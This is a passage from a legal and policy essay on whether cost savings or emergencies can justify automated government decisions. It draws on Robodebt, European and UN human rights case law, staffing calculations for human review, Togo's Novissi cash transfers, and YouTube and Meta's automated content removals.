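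Human officials had assessed Eldridge, so the Court did not consider whether software could replace them. A judge who applied the *Mathews* test to that question would value human review only for the mistakes it prevents. The test leaves out dignity, as the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw complained in 1976, and it also leaves out role-reversibility. If a program made fewer mistakes than the officials, the government would probably win even if the program saved nothing.

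European human rights law lets governments cite cost to justify limiting some rights but not others. Article 8 of the European Convention lists "the economic well-being of the country" among the aims that can justify interfering with private life. Article 3, which prohibits inhuman treatment, lists no such aims. If judges derived a right to a human decision from Article 8, governments could therefore use the budget arguments that Redemocratize would exclude.

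### Robodebt and the savings that never came

A court that weighs savings has to know whether they are real, and governments can be badly wrong about this. In May 2015 the Australian government adopted measures against benefit overpayments and expected them to save A$1.7 billion over five years, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). Most of the money was to come from a scheme later known as Robodebt, which Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) say was meant to save labour costs and recover more overpayments.

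The scheme compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with the income recorded by the tax office. Entitlement to benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but the scheme often had only an annual figure, which it divided evenly over the year.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while claiming. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 each fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100, the agency calculates that it overpaid her by A$200 a fortnight and demands A$2,600, although she owes nothing. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford explained on Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and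 the academic year don't coincide.

Officials had good evidence of the problem before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts officials had calculated by hand. A government lawyer advised the same year that averaged debts might not comply with social security legislation. Officials then removed the references to averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet, which instead contained an assurance that the agency would not change how it assessed income.

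From 2016, an online system notified people of the discrepancy and left them to disprove it, often with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't, the agency could raise a debt based on the average. The agency's interventions rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week.

Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney (2026) in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The press often cites a lower figure of 433,000 people, which counts those identified in a class action. An earlier inquiry report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the government had pursued about 381,000 people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The later official inquiry linked at least three suicides to the scheme, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

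The government stopped raising debts solely on averaged income in November 2019, the same month the Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful. The government settled the class action in 2020. According to TRT World, the settlement covered over A$720 million the government had unlawfully claimed, another A$400 million it had unlawfully demanded, and A$112 million in compensation. The claimants appealed after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, and the government agreed to pay more.

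On 23 June 2026 a judge approved the second settlement, worth A$548.5 million including costs. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it. That averages about A$3,800 each. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government has since planned a law to exempt these payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits.

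The government spent A$971 million on running Robodebt and winding it back, and saved an estimated A$406 million, according to the Royal Commission's accounts, which the prime minister read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. That left the government A$565 million worse off by 2023, and the second settlement raises the loss to about A$1.1 billion. Press reports put the cost at A$2.4 billion, but that is a worse measure of what taxpayers lost because it includes A$1.75 billion in debts that the government repaid or cancelled, most of which was never its money.

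Saving money would count as a legitimate aim in many courts, but Robodebt had no legal basis, so it would have failed the three-part test before a judge weighed any savings. It therefore leaves open whether cost can ever justify automation, but it shows why a court shouldn't accept a ministry's forecast without testing it. Robodebt's forecast included the money that the debts would bring in but left out most of the cost of raising false debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the departments document the assumptions behind such estimates and give them to the finance ministry to test.

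### How far automation caused the harm

In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summarised the Royal Commission's message as "there should have been a human in the loop". AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that nobody had meaningfully intervened in calculating or notifying debts during the online phase. But a person who applied the averaging rule to the student's file would also have concluded that she owed A$2,600.

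The scheme was unlawful because of the rule it applied. Carney lists three legal faults: the agency used average income in place of actual fortnightly income, it made people disprove their debts, and it lacked evidence that could establish a debt. The agency could have committed all three without a computer. Australian social security law already allowed it to use computer programs to make decisions, so the automation itself was probably lawful.

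Adding people did not fix the scheme either. The online system worked so badly, according to the Attorney-General's Department, that the agency had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, yet averaging continued until 2019. Colleen Taylor, a frontline worker, noticed what was wrong and raised her concerns with the head of the department, but she had no power to change the rule.

Automation still caused much of the damage. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and usually only when the recipient agreed and other information suggested the answer was reliable. The software had no such discretion. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission described it as an "extremely rigid" system of business rules. Even if every intervention had produced a debt, the old pace of 20,000 interventions a year would have led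 to about 80,000 debts in four years, roughly a tenth of the actual number.

The averaging rule was also connected to the automation, because it was designed to avoid the need for a person to consider each debt. To establish what someone earned in a particular fortnight, an official had to obtain payslips or contact an employer, which took time. Averaging let the agency skip this work, which made it very useful to a department under pressure to save money. If the law had required a competent person to consider every debt, the agency would have gained much less from averaging. A right to a human decision would therefore probably have prevented most of the false debts, but only if officials had been free to reject the average.

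ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reported that digital rights advocates wanted Australia to adopt protection closer to the GDPR's. The Royal Commission recommended less: a clear route to review, published algorithms, and a body to audit automated decisions. Carney thinks the reforms since then have restored adequate ways for individuals to correct mistakes but have neglected harm to whole groups. He doubts that, under the pre-reform system, anything short of a change of government would have ended a lawful scheme with all of Robodebt's other faults.

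### When the state cannot afford enough officials

The European Court of Human Rights does not accept poverty as an excuse for inhuman treatment, even though a government that has no money for officials seems to deserve more sympathy than one that prefers to spend it elsewhere. Ukraine held Borislav Poltoratskiy on death row, locked around the clock in a cramped cell without natural light. In *Poltoratskiy v Ukraine* (2003), the Court acknowledged the country's serious economic problems but held that a lack of resources cannot in principle justify prison conditions so poor that they violate Article 3.

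The European Court of Human Rights is a little more lenient about delays. In *Zimmermann and Steiner v Switzerland* (1983), two residents living near Zurich airport waited almost three and a half years for the country's highest court to decide their claim for compensation over noise and pollution. The Court said that a state is not liable for a temporary backlog if it acts promptly to clear it. But the Swiss backlog had lasted for years, and the government had not done enough to reduce it. The Court held that states must organise their legal systems so that courts can decide cases within a reasonable time.

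The UN Human Rights Committee took a similar view of a much poorer country in *Lubuto v Zambia* (1995). Bernard Lubuto, who had been sentenced to death, waited eight years from his arrest to the end of his appeal. Zambia explained that its judges had to write out testimony by hand because they lacked transcribing equipment. The Committee recognised the country's economic difficulties but found a violation, because the rights in the Covenant are minimum standards that every party has accepted. Software that transcribes hearings could have saved the judges time while leaving the decisions to them.

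These rulings would help a claimant only if she already had a right to a human decision. They establish that a state can't excuse a breach by citing a lack of money, but cost can still influence what a court thinks the right requires. When judges decide what counts as a reasonable time, they already make some allowance for backlogs. In the same way, a court could decide that "effective review" of a parking fine means five minutes of an official's time. To exclude cost completely, a drafter would have to specify what the human reviewer must do and also rule out cost as an excuse for not doing it.

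Treaties on social rights give more leeway to states with little money. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires a state to use the maximum of its available resources to realise these rights progressively. Under the monitoring committee's General Comment 3 (1990), a government that blames a lack of resources for failing to meet its minimum core obligations must show that it has made every effort to use all its available resources to meet them first.

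General Comment 19 (2007) defines the core of the right to social security, which includes access to a scheme that provides enough for essentials such as food, basic housing and healthcare. It also requires due process before a state withdraws a benefit, including reasonable notice, full information and a legal remedy, but it does not require a human to make the first decision.

A poor country could use the minimum core to argue for automation. Suppose it has $10 million a year for a food benefit of $100 per person. If officials assess claims at a cost of $10 each, the budget covers about 91,000 people. If software assesses them for $1 each, it covers about 99,000. A strict rule requiring human decisions would leave about 8,000 people without food aid. The government would still have to show that it could not find the extra $900,000 or so elsewhere, for example in its defence budget. If it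 couldn't, the Committee would have a strong reason to prefer feeding people to employing assessors, at least for claims that the software approves.

A government cannot suspend a right to a human decision simply by declaring its budget problems an emergency. In 1984, a group of international lawyers met in Siracusa, Italy, and drafted principles on when states may restrict or suspend rights under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Siracusa Principles state that economic difficulties by themselves cannot justify a derogation. They are not binding, but courts and scholars often cite them. A government could still give a lack of money as a reason to limit the right in ordinary times, if the text establishing the right allowed that.

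### Delay as a harm

Redemocratize is right that "speed in the denial of benefits is not justice", but people who are entitled to benefits need them promptly. In *Deumeland v Germany* (1986), a widow claimed a supplementary pension, arguing that her husband had died because of an accident on his way home from work. The German courts took nearly eleven years to reach a final decision, and she died before they finished. The European Court found a violation of her right to a hearing within a reasonable time. General Comment 19 also requires states to provide benefits in a timely manner.

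Shany points out that people may have good reason to demand AI where it serves them better, including by giving them prompt access to public benefits, and could express that demand as a right. A quick payment may also be part of an effective remedy for someone whose rights the state has violated. Langford (2020), in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, argues that human rights lawyers should try to minimise danger from both machines and people. He notes that bureaucracies were arbitrary and biased long before they used computers, and that Norway had fully automated its housing benefit calculations by 1972. He also warns against judging automation by its scandals alone. Software in Ontario made 1,132 errors about people's eligibility for payments, but he found little sign of the same problem in later audits.

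Shorter waits are the best argument for automation, because they benefit the people whom the right is supposed to protect. But this argument mainly supports automatic approvals. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims a month and its officials can decide 5,000. If a person must decide every claim, 30,000 people will be waiting after six months. If software approves the 6,000 clearest claims and refuses none, officials can decide the other 4,000 and no backlog builds up.

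Delay does not give the state a comparable reason to automate decisions to end an existing benefit, because the state can keep paying until an official reviews the case. The public budget then bears the cost of the delay, so the government's argument for automation is again about saving money.

New applicants whom the software does not approve are in a harder position. A quick refusal may help them, because they can then appeal or look for help elsewhere, which they cannot do while waiting in a queue. A state could instead make provisional payments, an interim automated measure in the applicant's favour, until an official decides. Applicants could be harmed if the state later demanded the money back, as people were by Robodebt's repayment demands. A law on provisional payments should therefore allow recovery only from people who gave false information.

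In *R (Detention Action) v First-tier Tribunal* (2015), the English Court of Appeal considered how much fairness a state may give up for speed. Detained asylum seekers had two working days to appeal against a refusal, and the tribunal normally had to hear the appeal within seven. The government could argue that a fast appeal also meant less time in detention. The court accepted that speed and efficiency mattered but struck down the rules as structurally unfair, because lawyers often could not meet their clients, take instructions and gather evidence in so short a time. Judges could take a case out of the fast track, but the court did not think this safeguard was enough.

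Every one of these appeals had a human judge, so the case supports giving people enough time to present their appeals, whoever decides them, but is not a direct argument against software. It undermines a common defence of automation, that people who need a slower process can always ask for one. If lawyers struggled to get their clients out of the fast track, someone who receives an automated letter and has no lawyer will find it even harder to get a human decision.

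### How many reviewers a state would need

The number of officials that a right to human judgment requires depends mostly on which decisions it covers. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 adverse decisions a month, such as refusals and penalties, a proper review takes 30 minutes, and each reviewer has 120 working hours a month after leave, training and meetings. Reviewing every decision would take 5,000 hours a month and require about 42 reviewers. If only 10 percent of the people affected asked for a review, the work would take 500 hours and require about four reviewers.

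If the agency also grants 40,000 claims a month, and these take as long to consider, a rule covering every decision would require 167 more reviewers. They would spend most of their time confirming decisions in the claimant's favor.

| Rule | Cases a human considers each month | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Review on request, used by 10 percent | 1,000 | About 4 |
| Human decision in every adverse case | 10,000 | About 42 |
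| Human decision in every case | 50,000 | About 208 |

In this example, the broad reading of Redemocratize's principle, which would require a human decision even for approvals, would cost five times as much as the narrow one. It would also make people wait for money that nobody disputes they should have. Exempting approvals would remove most of the cost while reducing protection very little.

The choice between 42 reviewers and four is harder. If a reviewer costs €5,000 a month, reviewing every adverse case costs about €21 per decision. Review on request is far cheaper, but it misses people who don't ask. Suppose the software gets 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions wrong and 300 of those people request a review. Even perfect reviewers would leave 700 mistakes uncorrected. The agency could correct those too by reviewing every adverse case, which would cost another €187,500 a month, or about €270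 per mistake. That seems clearly worth paying if each mistake deprives someone of a benefit of €500 a month.

If the software made only 100 mistakes and 30 of those people asked for a review, the extra cost would rise to about €2,700 per mistake. A government might accept that to prevent someone from losing their only income, but hardly to correct a €40 parking fine. Real reviewers would miss some mistakes and introduce others, which would make each correction more expensive. The argument from cost becomes stronger as software improves, so a government that makes this argument should have to prove how accurate its software is.

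The 30-minute figure is an assumption. If a disability case took three hours, the agency would need 250 reviewers for its 10,000 adverse decisions. Even so, careful work can be cheaper than automation that goes wrong. Suppose Australia had paid officials to spend five hours on each of Robodebt's 794,000 debts. At 1,440 working hours a year, this would have taken about 2,760 person-years. At A$100,000 per person-year, it would have cost about A$276 million, less than half of what the scheme had lost by 2023. The officials would have recovered less money than the government hoped, because most of the debts did not exist.

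These figures help to explain where Shany's exception for routine matters, such as tax calculations and parking tickets, should apply. Such decisions are numerous and usually low-stakes, so a full human review of each would be expensive and prevent little harm. Review on request is a sensible minimum.

Robodebt shows how a government could abuse the exception by presenting an inference as arithmetic. Ministers insisted for years that the agency was calculating debts as it always had, but the student's supposed earnings of A$500 a fortnight were an inference about facts that she disputed. The exception should therefore cover calculations from facts that the person has confirmed or had a real chance to correct, but not inferences that the state makes to her disadvantage. Shany suggests that governments may need stronger reasons to use AI for a task than to have people do it, partly because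 AI can infringe rights quickly and on a large scale.

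## Whether an emergency can justify automated decisions

A government facing an epidemic or a war can make a better argument for automation than one trying to save money, because it may be unable to find and train enough officials in time, however much it spends. Redemocratize rejects both arguments, but the main treaties let a state derogate from many rights if it meets several conditions.

### What the state would have to show

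Suppose a new protocol to the European Convention gives people a right to human review and allows states to derogate from it. An epidemic closes much of one country's economy, and benefit claims double. The government suspends human review of refusals for six months and leaves the decision to refuse a claim to software.

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), a summary of case law by the Court's registry, judges first ask whether the right's ordinary exceptions permit the measure. They consider a state's derogation from the Convention only if those exceptions don't. Most European governments didn't need to derogate during the Covid-19 pandemic, and only ten of the Council of Europe's 47 member states did.

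If the government does need to derogate, it must first show a threat to the life of the nation. In *Lawless v Ireland* (1961), the Court defined this as a crisis that affects the whole population and threatens "the organised life of the community". The Convention's ordinary restrictions must also be plainly inadequate. Judges usually defer to governments on whether such a crisis exists, but in *Dareskizb v Armenia* (2021) the Court held that Armenia had not shown that post-election protests threatened the life of the nation. A backlog at a benefits office would not qualify, so the government would have to rely on the epidemic that caused it, which probably would.

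The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also requires an official proclamation of the emergency. A state can meet this requirement fairly easily. In *Brannigan and McBride v United Kingdom* (1993), the European Court accepted a minister's statement to the House of Commons. A ministry's internal instruction to stop reviewing files would not be enough, because neither the public nor other states would know about it.

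The emergency must also have changed the law on which the government relies. Turkey declared a state of emergency after the attempted coup of July 2016, and courts then detained people under a statute that the emergency had not changed. The Court held that the derogation did not excuse detention without evidence, because the statute still required evidence. By the same reasoning, if a ministry had already stopped reviewing refusals before an epidemic began, in breach of its own rules, it could not use the epidemic as an excuse.

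Strict necessity would be the hardest condition to meet. Judges consider whether ordinary law would have been enough, whether the measure is a genuine response to the crisis, what safeguards remain and whether judicial control was feasible. The government would have to explain why it could not borrow staff from other ministries, let software approve the clearest claims, or pay refused applicants provisionally. Above all, it would have to explain why it abolished the reviews instead of postponing them, since officials might have time to read the files a few months later.

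The government could cite *Baş v Turkey* (2020) in reply. There the Court accepted that a state would be defenceless if it had to provide every safeguard from the outset, and that it may improve its procedures over time. But the Court applies the test more strictly as an emergency becomes less intense. A government might therefore justify suspending review for the first few weeks, while it reorganised its staff, but not for the remaining five months.

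Emergency powers also tend to spread to people who have little to do with the emergency. After terrorist attacks in France, the government put activists under home curfew because it suspected them of planning violence at a climate summit. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* page lists the case. Judges ask whether a government used its powers for the purpose that justified them. If our hypothetical ministry also stopped reviewing parking fines, it would struggle to show how that related to the epidemic.

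A derogation may not discriminate without justification. When the United Kingdom derogated in 2001 to detain foreign terrorism suspects, British citizens who posed a similar threat stayed free. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court agreed with Britain's highest court that this made the measure disproportionate. A government that suspended human review only for asylum seekers, on the ground that there were too many of them, would be open to the same objection.

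The state must notify the other parties to the treaty through the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. The Convention sets no deadline, but according to the guide, twelve days was acceptable and three months was too long. Without an official and public notice, the derogation clause does not apply. Notification costs a government almost nothing, and claimants and foreign governments learn from it which protection the state has withdrawn.

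Time limits are the weakest of the conditions on derogation. The European Court of Human Rights' factsheet *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022) describes derogation as temporary. Yet the guide acknowledges that the Court has never explicitly required the emergency itself to be temporary, and the United Kingdom relied on the conflict in Northern Ireland to justify derogating for many years. States must keep the need for their measures under review, but *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, a study of state practice, argues that governments misuse the clause to derogate for long periods.

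A drafter who wanted to allow derogation from human review could avoid this problem by making each suspension lapse after, say, 30 days unless parliament renews it.

### Security threats in EU law

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has no derogation clause, so the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applies the limitation test even to measures against terrorism. It has ruled several times on software that searches the records of millions of people for possible terrorists.

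In Opinion 1/15, the CJEU (2017) reviewed a draft agreement under which airlines would send passenger records to Canada. Canadian software would compare this unverified data with preset models, so some mistakes were inevitable. The EU's data protection supervisor thought the margin of error was significant. The Court therefore required every positive result to be individually re-examined "by non-automated means" before Canada took any measure against a passenger.

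*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned a French law that let the government order telecoms companies to run programs that searched their customers' traffic and location data for terrorist threats. The CJEU held that such analysis interferes with people's rights whatever the state later does with the data, and may deter them from speaking freely. It allowed the analysis only when a state faced a serious and genuine threat to national security, and again required a person to re-examine each result before the state acted on it. A German Bundestag (2021) legal briefing quotes a further condition, that a court or an independent body whose decisions are binding must be able to review the order authorising the analysis.

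The EU's directive on passenger records already required officials to check every match. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the CJEU (2022) explained what the check involves. States must give the officials clear and objective criteria, and the officials must document their reviews. They may pass a match to the police only if they find a reasonable suspicion. If an official's conclusion differs from the program's result, the police must prefer the official's conclusion.

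The same judgment bars self-learning software that can change its own criteria without human review. The Court reasoned that it might be impossible to work out why such a program had flagged someone, which would make the official's check pointless and leave the passenger unable to challenge the result. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, suggests that the Court may also have introduced a duty to notify people of matches.

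Under these rulings, a court or independent body must normally review and approve a request before investigators retrieve a passenger's stored records. In a duly justified urgent case, investigators may retrieve the records first and obtain the review shortly afterwards. The Court mentioned no such exception for the human re-examination of a match, so even a terrorist threat does not let a state act against a passenger on the software's result alone.

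Human review of matches is feasible partly because airlines send passenger records 24 to 48 hours before departure and again when boarding closes, so officials usually have hours to check a match. The Court has not had to decide whether the check is still required when they have only seconds. It requires the check mainly because of the software's margin of error, and that reason would weaken if the software improved. The Court gave a stronger reason in a 2024 judgment on French measures against online piracy. It held that the review before officials link certain data about a suspected repeat infringer cannot be entirely automated, because someone has to weigh the investigation against the suspect's privacy.

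A state must also face a genuine terrorist threat, present or foreseeable, before it may process the passenger records of flights within the EU, according to *The Court considers that respect for fundamental rights requires that the powers* (2022), the CJEU's press release on the passenger records case.

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, takes a similar approach to live facial recognition. Police may use it in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding an abducted child or preventing an imminent attack, and only if national law permits it. They normally need authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an urgent case they can start without it but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the results.

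The article also forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect that rests solely on the system's output, even in urgent cases. Parliament and the Council thus allowed police to start using the software before a judge had considered the case, but did not allow it to decide what happens to the person it identifies. In practice, this protection depends largely on the officer who receives the alert. If a camera matches a man's face to a wanted bomber's, an officer with ten seconds to compare two photographs has little chance of noticing a mistake. It is easy to justify stopping the man to check his identity, but hard to justify holding him overnight without further evidence.

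### Judgments without individual assessment in Turkey

After the attempted coup, Turkey dismissed more than 125,000 public employees, many by listing their names in emergency decrees. It also prosecuted tens of thousands of people. The European Court had to consider how far an emergency excuses a state from examining each person's situation, although no machine decided any of the cases discussed here.

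A regional development agency dismissed Hamit Pişkin over alleged links with a terrorist organisation. In *Pişkin v Turkey* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights was prepared to accept a simplified procedure for immediately dismissing employees who had clearly taken part in the coup attempt. But the Turkish courts that heard Pişkin's challenge had shown no sign of examining his arguments in depth. The emergency decree did not prevent them from doing so, and Turkey's derogation could not excuse their failure. According to the general rule that the Court's guide draws from the case, courts must read an emergency decree as allowing enough scrutiny to prevent arbitrary decisions, unless the decree clearly excludes judicial supervision.

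In a dispute over automation, a government could cite *Pişkin* to defend quick first decisions in an emergency, and a claimant could cite it to demand a real review afterwards. The case does not establish that a person must make the first decision, or that software could never conduct a thorough review.

*Yalçınkaya v Türkiye* (2023) is closer to automated decision-making. Yalçınkaya, a teacher, was convicted of membership of a terrorist organisation, and the decisive evidence was that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. Turkish intelligence had obtained data from the app's server and drawn up lists of users. The offence required knowledge and intent, but the Turkish courts in effect presumed both from his use of the app. The European Court found that this violated the ban on punishment without law, from which no state may derogate.

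The lists contained errors. In December 2017, Turkish prosecutors acknowledged that other software had connected 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without the users' knowledge. A judge who treated a name on the list as proof of guilt would have convicted those people along with the app's real users.

Under this ruling, a program that convicted everyone on the list would clearly violate the Convention, but the human judges also violated it, because they did not assess each defendant individually. The same objection applies to mandatory death sentences. The analogy therefore supports a rule that even an emergency cannot justify replacing individual assessment with a presumption of guilt. It does not extend to a program that examined each defendant's messages for evidence of intent.

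### Cash transfers in Togo

The best evidence for emergency automation comes from Togo. In April 2020, about a month after the country's first confirmed case of Covid-19, the government launched Novissi, a programme that sent money to people's mobile phones. The government had no up-to-date register of poor households, and visiting people in person would have been slow and could have spread the virus. At first it used the occupations recorded in the voter register to find informal workers in and around the capital.

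Later that year, the government and the charity GiveDirectly extended the programme to the 100 poorest cantons. Researchers used satellite images to identify these cantons, then surveyed several thousand people by phone and trained a computer program to estimate poverty from patterns of phone use. People could enrol by phone and receive money if the program estimated that they lived on less than $1.25 a day. More than 50,000 rural people received payments.

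Emily Aiken and colleagues evaluated the method in *Nature* in 2022. It left out 4 to 21 percent fewer eligible poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered. A complete household register would have done better, but Togo did not have one. The program still missed about half of the poorest people it was meant to reach.

Novissi shows that a strict requirement for human judgment could do serious harm. Under the broad reading of Redemocratize's principle, an official would have had to consider every payment, and many families would have waited for money they needed for food. The realistic alternatives were a cruder rule that excluded more poor people, or no payment at all. The narrower reading would have let the program approve claims but not refuse them, so a person would have had to consider anyone it classified as too well off.

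Human review of rejections would have been difficult but perhaps possible. An official could have phoned a sample of rejected applicants, or everyone who complained, and asked about their circumstances. Because the budget was fixed, each successful review might have left less money for someone else. Still, the emergency gave Togo a strong reason to let software make the first decision, but a much weaker reason to refuse reviews once payments had begun.

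Since Novissi made its last payments more than five years ago, charities have used similar tools elsewhere. In October 2024, GiveDirectly sent $1,000 each to nearly 1,000 households in North Carolina after Hurricane Helene. A Google tool identified areas with both severe damage and high poverty, and an app for people on food assistance invited users there to enrol. The software selected where to offer money and took nothing from anyone, so this use resembles Togo's more than Michigan's or California's.

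### Automated removals at YouTube and Meta

YouTube's experience in the same months was less encouraging. In March 2020 it sent many of its moderators home and let software remove more videos without human review. YouTube is a company, so the treaties did not bind it directly, but it published unusually detailed figures on what happened.

| Quarter of 2020 | Videos removed | Removals appealed | Videos reinstated | Share of appeals that succeeded |
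|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25 percent |
| April to June | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 160,000 | 50 percent |

YouTube's removals almost doubled, and its reinstatements nearly quadrupled. The company had expected more mistakes and chose to remove too much rather than too little, especially where a video might endanger children or promote violent extremism. It generally didn't apply its usual penalties when no human had reviewed the video. In September 2020 it told the *Financial Times* that it was bringing back more human moderators.

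People are more likely to appeal when they think a removal was wrong, so the success rate of appeals is not the software's error rate. Fewer than 3 percent of removals led to an appeal. Some of the other 11 million videos were surely harmless, but nobody knows how many. If only one in 50 was, the software wrongly removed about 220,000 of them, more than the number YouTube reinstated.

YouTube kept appeals open throughout, even though it lacked moderators, because only the people who appealed needed a reviewer. This weakens the claim that an emergency that forces an organisation to automate its first decisions also forces it to abandon human review. But a benefit claimant has more at stake than most YouTube users, and she cannot feed her family while she waits for her benefits to be reinstated.

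Meta went further in a later crisis. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the company made its software quicker to remove violent content. The software took down an Instagram video of the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The user appealed, and Meta's systems rejected the appeal without human review. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, took up the case. The Board found that insufficient human oversight during the crisis had led to wrongful removals. Two months after the attack, Meta still had not restored its earlier settings, which is a reason to give emergency automation a fixed end date.

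### Medical triage

Medical triage is the hardest case for a rule without emergency exceptions, because interim decisions and later appeals cannot help someone who will die within minutes.

Some automated medical decisions are compatible with a right against automated denials. An implanted defibrillator, for example, detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, without waiting for anyone's approval. The patient agreed to the device beforehand, and the shock does not deprive anyone else of treatment.

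Giving one patient the last intensive care bed denies another treatment, but doctors often have at least some time to discuss the choice. Germany legislated for such choices in 2022, after its Constitutional Court ordered parliament to protect disabled people from discrimination in triage. The law required two experienced intensive care doctors to agree, even in urgent cases. If a patient was disabled, the doctors also had to consider the opinion of someone with relevant expertise, unless there was no time. In 2025 the Constitutional Court struck down the law because the federal parliament had lacked the power to pass it, not because doctors lacked the time to follow it.

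Scoring systems were also a poor substitute for doctors in the pandemic. Many American triage plans relied on the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. In 2021, Robert Raschke and colleagues tested it on 675 patients with Covid-19 pneumonia who needed ventilators. The score predicted deaths only slightly better than chance, and less accurately than age alone. A hospital that let software allocate ventilators by SOFA score would have saved time but chosen patients poorly.

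The hard case is a disaster with far more patients than staff. Suppose an explosion injures 200 people and five paramedics arrive. If an initial assessment takes 30 seconds, they need 20 minutes to assess everyone, and some people will die in that time. Now suppose a drone can measure each person's breathing and movement and rank all 200 in one minute. The paramedics could go straight to the people who need them most. If a rule forbade them to follow the ranking until they had assessed everyone themselves, some people would die who could have been saved.

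Following the ranking has irreversible consequences for the people near the bottom. If the drone mistakes an unconscious woman for a dead one, no later review can help her. But the paramedics could not have assessed her in time without neglecting someone else. The choice is between a machine's ranking and an arbitrary order, such as whoever lies nearest the ambulance. Paramedics in such disasters already follow simple checklists that leave little room for judgment.

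In an emergency, a strict right to human judgment could conflict with the right to life, which is also non-derogable and requires states to take reasonable steps to protect people. A drafter should therefore allow software to set the order of treatment when no competent person can assess the patients in time. The exception should end for each patient once a paramedic reaches them, and the paramedic must be free to ignore the ranking. It would not permit a hospital to withdraw a ventilator on the basis of a software recommendation, because a doctor is there to decide.

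This exception applies when a particular case leaves too little time for human judgment, whether or not the government has declared an emergency. It may cover decisions made after a bus crash on an ordinary day, but it would not cover most decisions made during a year-long epidemic.

### Interim automated measures

Most administrative emergencies leave more time for human judgment than a bus crash does. The state may need to act today, but a person can still consider the case next week. An automated measure can apply in the meantime, with a deadline for the human decision.

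The law should specify what happens if no human decides in time. If the measure continues, a short-staffed agency has an incentive to let the deadline pass, and a provisional suspension can last for months, as it did for the British claimants who went without benefits. If the measure lapses, the agency rather than the person bears the consequences of the delay. Similarly, Article 5 of the AI Act requires police to delete their results if an authority refuses permission.

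A deadline also limits how many people the state can affect at once. Suppose California had been allowed to freeze suspicious claims for 72 hours while an official read each file. Its staff could process 2,000 claims a day by hand, so it could have kept about 6,000 frozen at a time. It would have had to choose the most suspicious claims rather than stop 1.1 million payments at once.

The obvious objection is that criminals would have escaped with more money. Up to 500,000 of the suspended claims may not have been genuine, and a state that pays claims made with stolen identities for months may never recover the money. But software could safely have made more of the decisions that favour claimants. It could have asked everyone with a high fraud score to prove their identity and automatically released payment to those who did. Officials would have needed to read only the files of people who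 failed or did not respond. That group would still have been large, so the state would have had to accept some extra fraud or find more staff.

An interim measure must also be reversible in practice. An agency can repay a month's benefit, but it cannot undo the eviction of a claimant who could not pay her rent without it. So the safest interim measures give people something, such as a provisional payment or permission to stay in the country until an official decides. A freeze of a few days may be tolerable if the person has other money. Detention cannot be reversed, so software should never order it, even provisionally.

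A government that can pay people provisionally and review their cases later will struggle to justify derogation, because it would have to show that the emergency strictly requires it to abolish review.

### Reviewing claims during a surge

Suppose an epidemic increases an agency's workload from 50,000 claims a month to 100,000, and its software refuses 15 percent of them. Under the staffing assumptions used earlier, reading the 15,000 refusals would take 7,500 hours a month, or about 63 reviewers. Reading all 100,000 claims would take about 417 reviewers.

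Before the surge, at the same refusal rate, the agency needed about 31 reviewers to read its 7,500 refusals, or 208 to read every claim. If it reviews only refusals, it now needs about 32 more reviewers, whom it could probably borrow from other departments within weeks. A rule covering every decision would require 209 more reviewers than before the surge.

Suppose the agency finds no extra reviewers for three months. Its 31 officials can read about 7,500 refusals a month, but roughly 7,500 more go unread each month, so 22,500 people are waiting by the end. If the agency pays €500 at the end of each month to everyone still waiting, it will spend about €22.5 million. Hiring 32 reviewers at €5,000 a month each would have cost €480,000 for those three months. Provisional payments would give the government a strong reason to find reviewers quickly. But they would also go to many people whom the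 software had rightly refused, so a government might pay a smaller emergency amount and review the software's least certain refusals first.

California's surge was much larger, averaging 500,000 new claims a week, or about 2.2 million a month. If software had refused 15 percent of them, the state would have needed about 1,350 reviewers to review the refusals alone, and about 9,000 to review every claim. It could not have trained even 1,350 in the first weeks, so some reviews would have been late whatever the law required. A right to prompt review can allow for such delays without a derogation, because the European Court already tolerates a temporary backlog when a state acts quickly to clear it.
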